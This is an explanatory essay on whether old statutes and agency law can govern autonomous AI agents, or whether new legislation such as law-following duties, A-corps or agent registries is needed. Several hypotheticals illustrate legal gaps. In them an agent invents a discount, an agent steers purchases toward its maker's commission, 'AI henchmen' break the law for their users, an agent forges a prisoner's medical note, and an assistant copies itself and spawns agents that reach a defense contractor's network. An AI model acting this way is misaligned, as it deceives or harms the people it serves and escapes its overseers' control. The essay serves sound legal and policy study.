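# Can Old Statutes Govern Autonomous AI Agents, or Is New Legislation Needed?

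## What an AI agent is, and how a statute comes to cover it

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions toward a goal, such as phoning people or buying things, with little human direction at each step. Companies and individuals now use agents to shop, book travel, negotiate and send messages. Most U.S. law bearing on this conduct is older than the technology. The main federal law on robocalls, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), dates from 1991. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which bans unauthorized access to computers, dates from 1986, and the ban on deceptive business practices in Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act dates from 1938.

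Lawyers disagree about how much of a problem this is. Old statutes often cover new things. Theft law, for example, didn't need to be rewritten to cover laptops. But some statutes describe a particular machine, or a state of mind, that may be missing when an AI agent acts, and a judge can interpret the words only so broadly before effectively writing a new law. Most of the dispute is about which statutes judges can apply to AI agents through interpretation and which ones legislatures would have to change.

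### What makes software an agent

Most definitions of an AI agent are based on what the software does. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) uses the term for AI systems that can plan and carry out complex tasks with only limited human involvement. An early example is OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, which orders groceries and books flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* gives a similar definition, but adds that an agent adapts when its inputs change. By these definitions, software that buys a plane ticket is an agent, but a chatbot that only recommends a flight is not. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) identifies the use of outside tools, such as browsers and databases, as the critical difference. It also notes that the EU's AI Act has no legal definition of "agent". The drafters defined "AI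 system" broadly, by function, so that they would not have to keep updating the text.

Autonomy comes in degrees. Some agents ask a human to approve every action, and others run through a long chain of steps alone. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) suggests looking at how vague a goal the system can work from, how much its actions can affect, and how well it adapts when circumstances change. The degree of autonomy matters in law because, if a manager approved a particular offer, a court can ask what that manager knew.

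Suppose a company sells water filters and puts an AI agent on its phone lines. The AI firm that built the agent is the developer. The filter company is the deployer, because it puts the agent into service, and also the user, because its sales manager gives the agent the task of calling 10,000 households to sell filters. The agent phones people in a natural-sounding synthetic voice, answers their questions and takes orders. On one call, a woman hesitates over the $400 price, and the agent offers her 30 percent off as a first-time buyer. She orders, but the company has no first-time discount. Nobody at either company told the agent to offer one, and the filter company charges her card the full $400.

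AI agents already make mistakes about prices. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts a social media post about a customer who got an 80 percent discount out of a small British firm's chatbot and placed an order worth thousands of pounds, which the firm then cancelled. The Australian supermarket chain Woolworths had an AI agent that got prices wrong. The likely reason, according to the University of Sydney (2026), is that a language model produces answers from patterns it has learned and has no access to current prices unless someone connects it to a live database. Many of these mistakes probably never reach a lawyer. Desai and Riedl's *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) mentions a chief executive who honored the wrong prices that the company's software had quoted.

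### One word, three meanings

"Agent" had a legal meaning long before it had a computing one. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of the common law that judges often follow, defines a legal agent as a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. For example, a human sales rep is a legal agent of the company.

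An AI agent is not automatically an agent in the legal sense. The Restatement's drafters called computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", meaning tools. Kolt describes this as the apparent consensus but notes two weaknesses. The drafters wrote "at present", which leaves room for a different rule as the technology improves, and they cited only one article in support, omitting earlier scholars who had argued the opposite. One of those scholars held that if a business uses a computer the way it would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike.

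Desai and Riedl think that would be a mistake. They say a software agent extends what a person can do, while a legal agent extends the principal's legal personality, and blurring the two could give software its own rights and shield its owner from liability. That worry seems fair, but keeping the categories apart leaves a gap. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that an AI agent's actions have legal consequences much as a human agent's do, but without the means of identification, accountability and enforcement that agency law developed for humans.

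Government agencies are unrelated to either meaning of "agent", so "regulator" is the safer word for them. The two that matter most here are the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FCC regulates interstate communication by telephone, radio, television, satellite and cable. Under the TCPA, it writes the detailed rules on robocalls and can fine callers who break them. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive practices across most of the economy and shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. Its main consumer protection power is Section 5, under which it investigates companies and brings cases against them.

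### How an old statute reaches a new technology

One way a statute comes to cover AI agents is through the courts. When somebody sues, a judge decides whether the words Congress wrote cover what the defendant did, usually by asking what those words meant to readers when Congress wrote them. Amazon's suit against Perplexity, over an AI agent that shopped through customers' Amazon accounts, raised this question about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Courts can do a great deal this way, but they act only after someone sues, and they can't add language to the statute.

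A regulator can move sooner if Congress gave it the power. In the TCPA, Congress ordered the FCC to write regulations and allowed it to exempt some kinds of calls. The FCC can make a rule, normally after public comment, or issue a declaratory ruling, which is a formal statement of how it reads existing law. In 2024, it issued a declaratory ruling that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the TCPA.

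Regulators can also loosen the law. Swenson (2026) reported in October, in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, that the FCC was taking comments on a petition from the Club for Growth, a conservative group. It sought a waiver to let political groups use artificial voices, including AI-generated ones, in unsolicited calls to cellphones. Either way, a regulator has only the powers its statute gives it, and since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, a court need not accept the regulator's reading of an ambiguous phrase.

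The legislature can amend the statute's text. In the U.S. Code (1999), the TCPA's robocall ban applied to any person "within the United States", which left out call centers abroad. Congress later extended the ban to callers outside the country whose recipients are inside it. A judge probably could not have reached that result by interpretation.

Legislatures can also move responsibility from one party to another. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which Interface cites as an example, the person in charge of a car in self-driving mode is not criminally liable for how it drives. The manufacturer or software developer is responsible instead. Interface would like a similar scheme for AI agents, with liability shifting toward developers as users lose control. Courts applying ordinary negligence law might move in that direction over many years, but they couldn't create the whole scheme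 at once.

### Standards and specific definitions

How far courts and regulators can apply a statute to AI agents without new legislation depends a lot on how Congress drafted it. Section 5 sets a broad standard, banning "deceptive" acts and leaving the FTC and the courts to decide which acts those are. A false discount can be deceptive whether it comes by letter, from a salesman or from an AI agent, so the wording doesn't need to be amended to cover AI agents.

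The TCPA, by contrast, uses specific terms. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment* defines an "automatic telephone dialing system" as equipment with the capacity to store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and to dial them. Software that works down a list of past customers without such a generator falls outside the definition, however many people it calls. The phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice" matters more for AI callers. It too is specific, since it refers to a kind of voice regardless of whether the call does any harm. Congress did not define the phrase in the statute, so courts have to decide what it includes.

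A specifically worded statute lets a business know in advance what it may do, and a person suing over a robocall has to show only what sort of voice was on the line and that she never consented. But the statute may not cover a later technology that does the same job with different parts. A standard is more likely to cover new technology, though often nobody knows quite what it requires until a regulator or a court has applied it to a case.

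Some specific definitions last longer than others, though. The E-SIGN Act of 2000, which made electronic signatures valid, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means "used independently to initiate an action" or to respond to records without a human reviewing each step. The law firm Baker McKenzie thinks this is broad enough to cover modern AI agents, and that seems right, because the definition describes what the agent does, whereas Congress had defined the autodialer by a component inside it.

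### Four questions and one invented discount

To find out whether a given statute covers something an AI agent did, one has to ask:

1. Whose act is it?
2. Does the conduct match the statute's words?
3. What state of mind does the statute require?
4. Who can enforce it, and what remedy do they get?

A statute can do well on three of these and still not help the person who was harmed. The water filter company has problems with all of them.

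If the AI agent is a tool, the invented discount is the company's own act, much as if it had printed the wrong price in a catalog. If the agent is more like a sales rep, we have to ask whether it had authority to offer the discount. Actual authority depends on what the agent "reasonably believes" the principal wants, in the American Law Institute's wording, which is an awkward test to apply to software. Apparent authority avoids this difficulty because it depends on what the company's conduct led the customer to believe. Hinojosa argues that a chatbot with the company's branding and an official customer service role gives people every reason to rely on it.

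Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after his flight. Before a Canadian tribunal, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable. California's legislature has since barred a related defense. According to Baker McKenzie, a defendant there can no longer plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though it can still contest causation and foreseeability. Neither the ruling nor the California law settles how to divide the blame between the filter company and the developer. E-SIGN doesn't help much either, since a contract made through an electronic agent holds only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound."

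**Does the conduct match the words?** The conduct here is the call and the discount. The TCPA deals with the call. With some exceptions, it bars using an artificial or prerecorded voice to call cellphones and home lines without the recipient's prior express consent. The FCC considers an AI-generated voice artificial. A defendant could argue that Congress in 1991 was thinking of machines that played a message and could not hold a conversation. The TCPA's robocall ban does not address false prices, and the discount fits much more easily under "deceptive" in Section 5.

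**What state of mind does the statute require?** This can vary even within one statute. A person who sues over a robocall under the TCPA can recover $500 per violation without proving what the caller knew. If the caller acted "willfully or knowingly", the court may triple the award. If none of the 10,000 households had consented, and all of them sued and won, the company would owe $5 million, or up to $15 million if its violations were willful or knowing. When the caller intended the violation, the FCC can add up to $10,000 to its own penalty and has four years instead of one to start a case.

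The discount is a harder case because fraud generally requires an intent to deceive, and it is not clear that anyone here had one. Neither the sales manager nor the developer knew about the offer. It is unsettled whether a court could find the intent in the software, or in a decision to deploy it without checking its prices.

**Who can enforce it, and what remedy do they get?** The TCPA gives the woman a private right of action, meaning she can sue the company herself over the call and recover her actual loss or $500, whichever is greater. She also lost $120 over the discount. The wording of Section 5 fits that loss best, but only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so she can't sue under it. The FTC is unlikely to open a case over a single phone call, and she would probably do better with a contract claim or a claim under her state's consumer protection law.

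## The case that existing law is enough

Lawyers at several firms that advise businesses on AI agents think American law already covers most of what agents do. Some of the companies that build agents agree. TechTarget reported that Erica Finkle, Meta's AI policy director, counts consumer protection law, contracts and industry-specific rules among the guardrails for agents. These people have an interest in the answer, since a new statute would mostly bind them or their clients. Still, their arguments, some of which predate the technology, are good.

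Proponents argue that existing law is enough in most cases. Some old statutes fit agents badly, but proponents think judges and regulators can cope with that, and that a separate body of law for agents would make things worse.

### General rules and the law of the horse

Most statutes ban conduct without mentioning the tools used. A landlord whose AI agent turns away families with children has the same problem under fair housing law as one whose receptionist does it. Venable's *Agentic AI Is Here* (2026), a law firm's guide, treats agents as part of the same line of technology as algorithmic trading and fraud detection software. On that view, which laws apply depends on what the agent does, whom it affects and how a business uses it.

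Earl (2025), a partner at the law firm Perkins Coie, goes further in *Agentic AI Is New—But We Already Have The Tools To Regulate It*. Earl thinks that consumer protection, privacy, wiretapping, product liability and antidiscrimination laws all apply to agents "with equal force", and that writing new law for every advance in AI would be "a fool's errand". One reason is that companies have to follow the rules in every state where they do business, and special rules for each new kind of AI would make that harder.

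The deeper reason comes from *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996), a talk by the federal appeals judge Frank Easterbrook at a University of Chicago conference on the law of cyberspace. The title came from a former dean of the law school there, who was proud that it offered no course on the law of the horse. Many cases involve people who sell horses, race them or get kicked by them. But reading every case about horse kicks would still leave someone with a poor grasp of injury law, because the principles behind those cases come from cases about other things. Easterbrook thought the law should treat computer networks the same way, by first working out sound rules for intellectual property and then applying them to networks.

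On this view, the water filter company's invented discount belongs with older cases about false prices. A judge would learn more from a case about a misprinted catalog than from one about a self-driving car, even though the latter also involves AI.

The existing laws that Earl's version relies on, though, include AI statutes that California, Colorado, Utah and Texas had recently passed. Such laws deal with things like algorithmic discrimination and bots that pass for humans, and they cover many agents without naming them. So Earl is arguing against a statute specifically about agents, and the argument partly depends on legislatures having already passed other laws about AI.

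### The people behind the agent

An AI agent has no money of its own and can't go to prison, so somebody else has to answer for it. Those who believe existing law is enough think a responsible person or company can nearly always be found. Baker McKenzie expects American courts and regulators to look to the people and companies behind an agent, and California's ban on blaming the AI's autonomy supports that view.

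The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, thinks English law can resolve most AI disputes without a special statute. It describes that law as a "well-developed flexible common law system", as quoted in Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026). In July 2026 the taskforce published a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, about harm that nobody set out to cause. The statement starts from the premise that an AI system has no legal personality, so a claimant has to find a person or company to sue, as Pinsent Masons explained when the draft came out. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, a business can't escape responsibility for false information just because a chatbot produced it.

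The statement doesn't bind any court. Negligence law, which judges made, is also easier to call flexible than a statute like the TCPA, whose words judges can't revise. Even tort law leaves some questions open. A defamation claim requires a person who published the defamatory words, and Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* points out that this person may be hard to identify when the words are AI output.

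Maarten Herbosch, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, thinks courts can handle problems like these by adjusting existing doctrines. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarizes his case against "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive. He would treat bad training data as a manufacturing defect, like a cracked weld in a ladder. He also thinks the difficulty of proving what an AI system caused is similar to a problem that medical malpractice law already deals with.

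### Contracts among the companies

Suppose a customer tells a shopping agent to buy two lamps and it buys twelve. The loss could fall on the customer, the shop, the company that offers the agent or the developer of the underlying AI model. Earl, who uses a similar example, admits that existing law doesn't necessarily settle which of them pays, but expects that their contracts mostly will.

There is good reason to let the companies settle this by contract. They probably know better than a legislature which of them can prevent the mistake cheaply, and they can change a contract much faster than Congress can change a statute. The theory comes from Easterbrook, who relied on the economist Ronald Coase's idea that when rights are clear and bargaining is cheap, people will reach a good arrangement even if the law starts them with a poor one. So lawmakers who don't know the best rule should pick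 one that the parties can easily reverse.

His example was whether authors should control the electronic distribution of their work. If free distribution turns out to be best, authors who hold the right can allow it. But if a statute abolishes the right and that turns out to be a mistake, authors can hardly bargain with every reader to get it back. The same reasoning would make the filter company liable to its customers for invented discounts. The company could then ask the developer to cover those losses, and the developer could charge more for the extra risk or refuse.

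This works between companies that negotiate, but the woman who paid $400 never saw their contract. Consumers who run shopping agents have often clicked through terms in which, as Desai and Riedl point out, the software company disclaims perfect operation. Easterbrook regarded such terms as part of the product, like the size of a computer's disk, and thought sellers had as much reason to offer good terms as good disks. That may be right when buyers notice the terms, but it doesn't help someone who only picked up the phone. Earl says regulators can push companies to put consumer protections into their contracts. That seems reasonable, but it depends on what powers the old statutes gave the regulators.

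### Legislating too early

Easterbrook expected whatever he knew about cyberspace to be out of date within five years, possibly five months. Everybody understood photocopiers, he noted, yet courts still couldn't agree on how far researchers could go in copying journal articles. He saw little chance that lawmakers would do better with computers, which were changing much faster. "Error in legislation is common", he wrote, and most of all when technology is moving quickly.

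Some of the best evidence for this comes from an essay written to disagree with him, *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999). By early 1999 Congress had passed two laws to keep internet pornography away from children, and courts had struck down part of one and blocked the other. In 1998 Congress also banned getting around software that protects copyrighted works. Lessig objected that the ban applies even to someone who gets around the software to make a copy that copyright law allows, so the software gets more protection than the copyright does.

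AI agents change at least as fast as the early web did. Earl called the technology "nascent" in September 2025. A few months later, while Desai and Riedl were still working on their article, somebody released OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer and can execute any command the user could type. It had two million weekly users before OpenAI bought it. A statute drafted a year earlier for agents with a fixed set of tools might well not have covered it.

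The 1991 robocall law complicates this argument because it was a technology statute too. Its narrow definition of an autodialer shows the danger of writing laws around technology that soon becomes outdated. But existing law therefore includes the mistakes of earlier legislatures, and leaving it alone preserves them. Easterbrook would probably have accepted some repairs, since he wanted lawmakers to clarify rules that computers had made unclear and to create property rights where none existed, as in internet domain names.

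### Lessig's reply

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, was in the audience in Chicago. In *The Law of the Horse*, he called Easterbrook's concern "a fair one" and agreed that law schools should teach subjects that shed light on law in general, but he thought cyberspace was one of those subjects.

Lessig described four things that constrain what people do: law, social norms, prices, and what he called architecture, meaning the way the world is built. For example, a person can't see through a wall, whether or not snooping is legal. Online, software takes the place of walls, and programmers can write it in many different ways.

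A ban on selling pornography to minors works in a shop because the clerk can see that the customer is a child. Websites in the 1990s couldn't tell. The same ban could apply to them word for word and still fail, because it relied on sellers being able to see their customers, which nobody had needed to write down. Lawmakers could change either the rule or the software. Lessig sketched a statute that would change the software by requiring browser makers to offer a children's mode that signaled to websites that the user was a minor.

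AI agents raise the same difficulty. The Regulatory Review describes an article by the law professor Christoph Busch on European consumer law, which requires sellers to disclose product information on the assumption that a person will evaluate it. When an AI agent does the buying, the seller can comply fully even if no person reads the information. The law still covers the sale, so asking only whether it applies would miss this problem.

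Lessig also doubted that merchants would write software that protected privacy unless the government gave them a reason to, because they gained from tracking their customers. He saw a different problem with private efforts against spam. One group kept a blacklist of mail servers that it thought helped spammers, and when it listed MIT's, Hewlett-Packard's system began blocking email from MIT. Lessig thought a law requiring labels on spam would be simpler. He wanted collective rules like this in only a fairly small number of cases, so he was closer to Easterbrook than one might expect.

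### Limits built into online commerce

Desai and Riedl, like Lessig, think software can do some of what law does, but they are more optimistic about the results. Their argument starts from how an agent acts, which is mostly through application programming interfaces (APIs), fixed formats for one program to send a request to another and get an answer back. To buy a record player, the agent has to send the shop's API a product number, an address, card details and credentials that identify the customer. The shop's system then contacts the card company's, and either business can refuse the purchase.

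In one example, a historian asks an agent for references on an obscure theory and forgets to set a price limit. The agent finds a rare book that two sellers' pricing programs have bid up to $24 million, which is what a book about flies once cost on Amazon. The agent tries to buy the rare book, but the card company declines the charge because it is over her credit limit, and the agent reports that the purchase failed.

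When an agent makes a smaller mistake, the customer can get an alert from her bank and dispute the charge. If one company's agents cause too many disputes, shops can refuse to deal with them, which gives the company a strong incentive to fix the problem. Commercial services that let software place phone calls also require an account, so a harmful caller is easier to trace. Desai and Riedl consider these checks arguably stronger than the discipline the law imposes on human agents, which relies mainly on the threat of liability.

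The checks are much better at catching a $24 million book than ordinary errors. Desai and Riedl cite a Washington Post reporter for whom OpenAI's Operator bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, without asking first. No credit limit would stop that. In the water filter case, the payment goes through because $400 is the real price and the bank doesn't know the agent offered $280. The woman could still dispute the charge, which would probably be quicker than suing.

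Conflicts of interest are harder. Suppose an AI agent pays $350 for a record player that another shop sells for $300, because the agent's maker earns a commission from the first shop. The customer had set a limit of $450, so nothing looks wrong to her. The shop and the agent's maker both profit, so neither has much reason to build a safeguard against such purchases. Lessig's point about privacy applies here almost unchanged. A human agent who took a secret commission would breach the duty of loyalty, and Desai and Riedl want developers to train AI agents to follow something like that duty.

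OpenClaw is a problem for them too, since an agent that controls the user's whole computer can get around limits that come from not knowing about an API. They reply that it still has to get past the login and identity checks of other people's systems. They still see a role for law. They insist that the companies behind agents must be responsible for those agents, and suggest that statutes might one day protect companies that can prove they followed best practice.

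### What would count against it

Defenders of existing law concede that applying it to agents may be hard. Earl accepts that agents' black-box nature may make it difficult to find out what went wrong. Desai and Riedl think it unclear how well product liability will work for software, whose sellers have long been able to disclaim liability. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar outside this camp whom Kolt quotes, thinks agency law stops being useful exactly where AI's speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble.

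These are mostly reasons why a claim might be slow, expensive or uncertain. A serious harm that no existing statute covers would be a much stronger objection, and criminal law is a likely place to find one. In *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, Peterson and Nolette (2025) warn that prosecutors may struggle to find any person or company criminally culpable for an agent's misconduct. They think legislatures may fill the gap, but that prosecutors may also turn to civil statutes. If the civil statutes work, that would support the case that existing law is enough.

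Civil law may also have a gap. According to Legal IT Insider, the UK taskforce found that developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for later harms they couldn't foresee. If the business that deployed the agent was careful too, the victim may have nobody to sue. But the law has always left some accident victims without compensation when nobody was at fault, so this alone would be weak evidence that existing law falls short. Stronger evidence would be a harm that goes unpunished or uncompensated only because an AI agent, rather than a person, caused it.

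A gap in one statute would justify amending only that statute. The case for relying on existing law would be much weaker if many statutes had gaps with the same cause, such as a mental-state requirement that prosecutors could almost never prove against a deployer. Congress would then have to fix the same fault in dozens of statutes, and might as well write a general law of AI agents.

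## The case for new legislation, narrow or broad

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a harm that would go uncompensated only because an AI agent caused it. A state prisoner needs daily medicine to save his eyesight. After he insults a guard, the warden punishes him by forging a doctor's note that tells the pharmacist to withhold the medicine, and his eyes never recover. Even if the state is immune from lawsuits, he can sue the warden under Section 1983, a federal law that lets people sue officials who violate their constitutional rights, and the state will probably cover the damages. But if an AI agent runs the prison and forges the note, he has no such claim, because the agent isn't a "person" under Section 1983. Suing the pharmacist won't work either, because the pharmacist believed the note.

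The prisoner could try suing the officials who put the agent in charge, but he would have to show they were deliberately indifferent to his medical needs, and they may never have heard of him. The simplest remedy is a new statute. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest Congress could let people sue the federal government directly when its AI agents break the law and hurt them, and states could do the same.

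Supporters of narrow legislation want to amend particular statutes or enact one general rule on who is legally responsible for an AI agent's acts. Supporters of broad legislation want to create things the law doesn't yet have, such as legal duties for the agents themselves, a public register of agents, or a new kind of company for agents to run.

### Laws that assume a human mind

The narrow and broad cases for new legislation both start from the complaint that existing law assumes a human is acting. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) point out that British law often decides liability by asking what a person expected, knew or intended when they acted. A person who deploys an AI agent may not know what it will do, and the agent may have information that the person lacks. Ritchie and colleagues worry that this could create an "accountability loophole". Artzt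 and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, find a similar assumption in the rules on authority, negligence and consent. They would have a company take on legal duties when it decides to let an agent act without human review.

Employer liability may not cover harm done by AI agents under existing law. An employer has to pay for many of the wrongs its employees commit at work, even if it was careful. But O'Keefe (2025) argues in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that this applies only if the employee has committed a wrong, and an AI agent currently has no legal duties to breach. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, also notes that it is difficult to hold a startup's founder vicariously liable for agents that work unsupervised.

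Courts can avoid asking whether the software did wrong by treating the agent as a tool of the company that deployed it. But if a statute also requires knowledge or intent, the company may have had neither. The objection to relying on old statutes is therefore strongest in criminal law and fraud, and it hardly applies to the TCPA's $500 award, which requires neither knowledge nor intent.

### Fair notice and a mandate

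People should be able to find out what the law forbids before they act. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the FCC's findings that a few curse words on Fox and a brief shot of nudity on ABC were indecent, because the FCC had adopted its stricter reading of the law only after the broadcasts. A business that used AI voices before the FCC's 2024 ruling might make a similar argument against a penalty.

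This argument mostly helps the first few defendants, because everyone else has notice once a regulator or an appeals court publishes its interpretation of the existing law. A company also doesn't need a statute about AI to know that it can't promise a customer a price of $280 and charge her $400.

Another question is who should decide, which O'Keefe and colleagues raise in arguing that AI agents should follow enacted law over values their developers choose. A federal bill has to pass two chambers that answer to different electorates, so one that becomes law usually has broad support. If the FCC then applies a phrase from 1991 to software that Congress hadn't imagined, it is using the support for one policy to carry out another, and voters who dislike the result can't vote out its commissioners.

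But Congress often wants regulators to apply existing statutes to new practices. It told the FCC to write rules under the TCPA, and it presumably chose a word as broad as "deceptive" in Section 5 because sellers keep inventing new tricks. The mandate argument is much stronger against a regulator that stretches a specific definition, such as that of an autodialer, than against one that applies a broad standard to new facts.

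Judges have a mandate to interpret statutes, but they decide one case at a time, usually after somebody has been hurt. O'Keefe and colleagues think lawsuits will often fail to deter lawless agents, because the lawbreaking may be hard to detect and causation hard to prove, and some defendants will be unable to pay. Speed makes this worse, because, as Ritchie and colleagues observe, an agent no better at fraud than a human scammer can still commit far more of it. Legislatures make mistakes too, as Easterbrook warned, but they can require a test or a license before anyone gets hurt, which courts mostly can't do.

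### One rule or dozens of amendments

Ritchie and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, think many British criminal statutes may have the gap described in the previous section. Parliament could add a passage about AI agents to the Computer Misuse Act, the Fraud Act and dozens of other laws. Ritchie and colleagues think it would be better to set out general principles once for how criminal liability applies when an agent is involved. These would also cover any statutes that Parliament would otherwise overlook.

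Congress has previously written single rules that apply across many statutes. The first section of the U.S. Code provides that "person" in a federal statute normally includes a corporation, so Congress doesn't have to repeat the definition in each statute. The E-SIGN Act likewise covered a wide range of transactions without amending every law that called for a signature.

A general rule about agents may be too vague. Ritchie and colleagues don't draft one, and drafting one is harder than it sounds. The rule could treat a deployer as having done whatever its agent did, and as having known whatever information the agent had. This is clear enough, but it could make the water filter company guilty of fraud over a discount that nobody there knew about. The rule could instead make the deployer liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. That is fairer, but it turns fraud into a kind of negligence,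 and companies would have to wait for the courts to tell them how much care is reasonable, when legislation was partly supposed to spare them that wait.

Even the word "deployer" could be hard to apply. Srinivasan (2026) argues that the liability frameworks now being developed assume a single agent, while in practice one agent often splits up a task and passes the pieces to agents from other companies. A rule written for the water filter company might not help much with a chain of five firms.

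A general rule works best when it answers one question. E-SIGN, for instance, settled whether an electronic signature counts and left the rest of contract law alone. A rule about agents could similarly settle who an agent's acts are attributed to and leave the required state of mind to each statute, though Parliament or Congress might still have to amend many of those statutes. Ritchie and colleagues would also update existing equality laws to address discrimination by AI systems, rather than use one rule for everything.

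### Putting duties on the software

O'Keefe and colleagues want to go much further. They are mainly concerned with future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. Some of these might be what they call AI henchmen, which are loyal to their users and break the law whenever it pays. A henchman would still obey many laws, in the way that a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. The proposal is to require law-following agents instead, at least where the stakes are high, and it works roughly like this:

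1. The law recognizes AI agents as "legal actors". It can attribute acts to them and impose duties on them, but it doesn't have to give them any rights. Small children are in nearly the opposite position, with rights but few duties.
2. Lawmakers choose which laws the agents must follow. Central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law matter most, and jaywalking matters much less.
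3. Courts or lawmakers decide how to handle mental states. A court might treat an agent as knowing whatever somebody typed into it, or read the reasoning it wrote out before acting. Lawmakers could also define offenses for AI agents that have no mental element.
4. The people who develop, possess, deploy or use agents have to make sure that those agents are law-following. This duty could range from reasonable care to strict liability.
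5. The government enforces these duties through damages and fines, and in some settings by testing agents before anyone may deploy them. Customers might also be able to cancel contracts that a lawless agent talked them into.

One objection to giving AI agents legal duties is that they are tools, and tools don't have duties. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that if a knife could detect that it was about to be used in a murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to retract. They are most confident about testing agents before the government uses them. They are unsure about private companies, because a licensing system could slow innovation and restrict personal liberty.

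A harder objection is that the agent has no money. If the water filter agent breaches a duty by inventing a discount, somebody else has to cover the woman's $120. O'Keefe answers that once the law can treat the agent's conduct as a wrong, employer liability can make the company pay. But a legislature could make the company pay directly, without giving the software any duties.

O'Keefe considers a simpler alternative, asking whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. Kolt notes that California and New York already use wording like this for some risks from advanced AI models. O'Keefe expects the comparison to stop working as agents start copying themselves, dealing with hundreds of people at once and using tools that no human can use. That may well happen, but a jury can easily imagine a human making a sales call. For ordinary commerce, a rule about deployers seems to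 get most of the benefit with much less new law. The case for duties on the agents themselves is stronger in the prison example, where immunity weakens the threat of damages and a test beforehand might have kept the agent from being used.

### Counting the agents

A duty on an agent is of little use if nobody can tell which agent broke it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine someone in 2030 who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been connecting through a defense contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist. The logs show that an agent with a particular build number approved the connection, but nobody admits to sending it.

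Arbel and colleagues separate two problems. "Thin" identity means connecting an AI's actions to a responsible human. "Thick" identity means working out which collection of software counts as one agent with stable goals, so that a penalty falls on the right one. Thick identity is much harder to establish. Copies of one model may have different tasks, while models from different companies may work as a unit. An agent can also gradually change its model and memory until nothing of the original remains, and outsiders have to guess its goals from its behavior.

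The law may not need thick identity. The law professor Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote, thinks the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. Arbel and colleagues reply that if a Walmart employee went on a killing spree, nobody would want a legal system that held Walmart liable but not the employee. The employee can choose not to kill, while the employer often can't foresee the killings. This comparison depends on AI agents changing their behavior in response to penalties, as people often do.

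They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. The AI in charge would hold a secret digital key and could issue limited permissions to other AIs, such as permission to spend up to $100. Any act done with valid credentials would legally be the company's act, and the company couldn't defend itself by arguing that a sub-agent had exceeded its authority.

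The A-corp would also hold the money and computing power that its AIs need. If it broke the law, a court could seize some of these assets. Arbel and colleagues expect the AI in charge to guard against such losses by sharing control only with AIs that have similar goals. They also expect badly run A-corps to go broke. Over time, each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent, so courts would not have to count the AIs inside it. The idea is ingenious but still a theory, and an agent that exists for ten minutes to book a flight may not act to protect the A-corp's long-term finances.

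An A-corp would have some money to pay victims, but Arbel and colleagues favor limited liability, so its owners would normally lose only what they had put in. Suppose the owners of the water filter business ran its calls through an A-corp with $20,000 in assets. If the 10,000 households won their $5 million, they could collect at most $20,000 from it. Courts can sometimes make owners pay, and Arbel and colleagues are open to a stricter rule if experience shows the need for one. Compulsory insurance could also protect people who never chose to deal with the A-corp.

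### Registering agents

The A-corp depends on a public register where a bank or a shop can check an agent's credentials. Others want registration without the new kind of company. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, counts registration and identification of autonomous agents as part of the legal infrastructure governments need to make and apply rules. *Law at the Speed of AI* sets out a detailed design in which every registered agent is a "legal object" tied to an identified person or company. Software would check the agent's acts against machine-readable legal terms while the agent worked. Existing technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to enter a system, but not who is legally responsible for what it did there.

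A more modest registry is before Congress. The AI AGENT Act, which Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) summarized in June, would create an FTC registry of trusted agents and give agents secure access to some large online platforms. Agents would have to act in the user's best interest and show websites that they had valid authorization. The registration system covers the companies that provide agents, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), and the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user. If an agent bought twelve lamps instead of two, the registry might help identify its provider, but the customer still wouldn't know whether she had to pay for all twelve.

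Criminals won't sign up for a register, and Arbel and colleagues agree that a voluntary one would fail. An agent can lie about its identity, some businesses would rather not ask, and a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check. Arbel and colleagues would therefore eventually require agents to show credentials when they transact and businesses to verify them, much as banks have to identify their customers. A business that didn't check could share liability for the harm.

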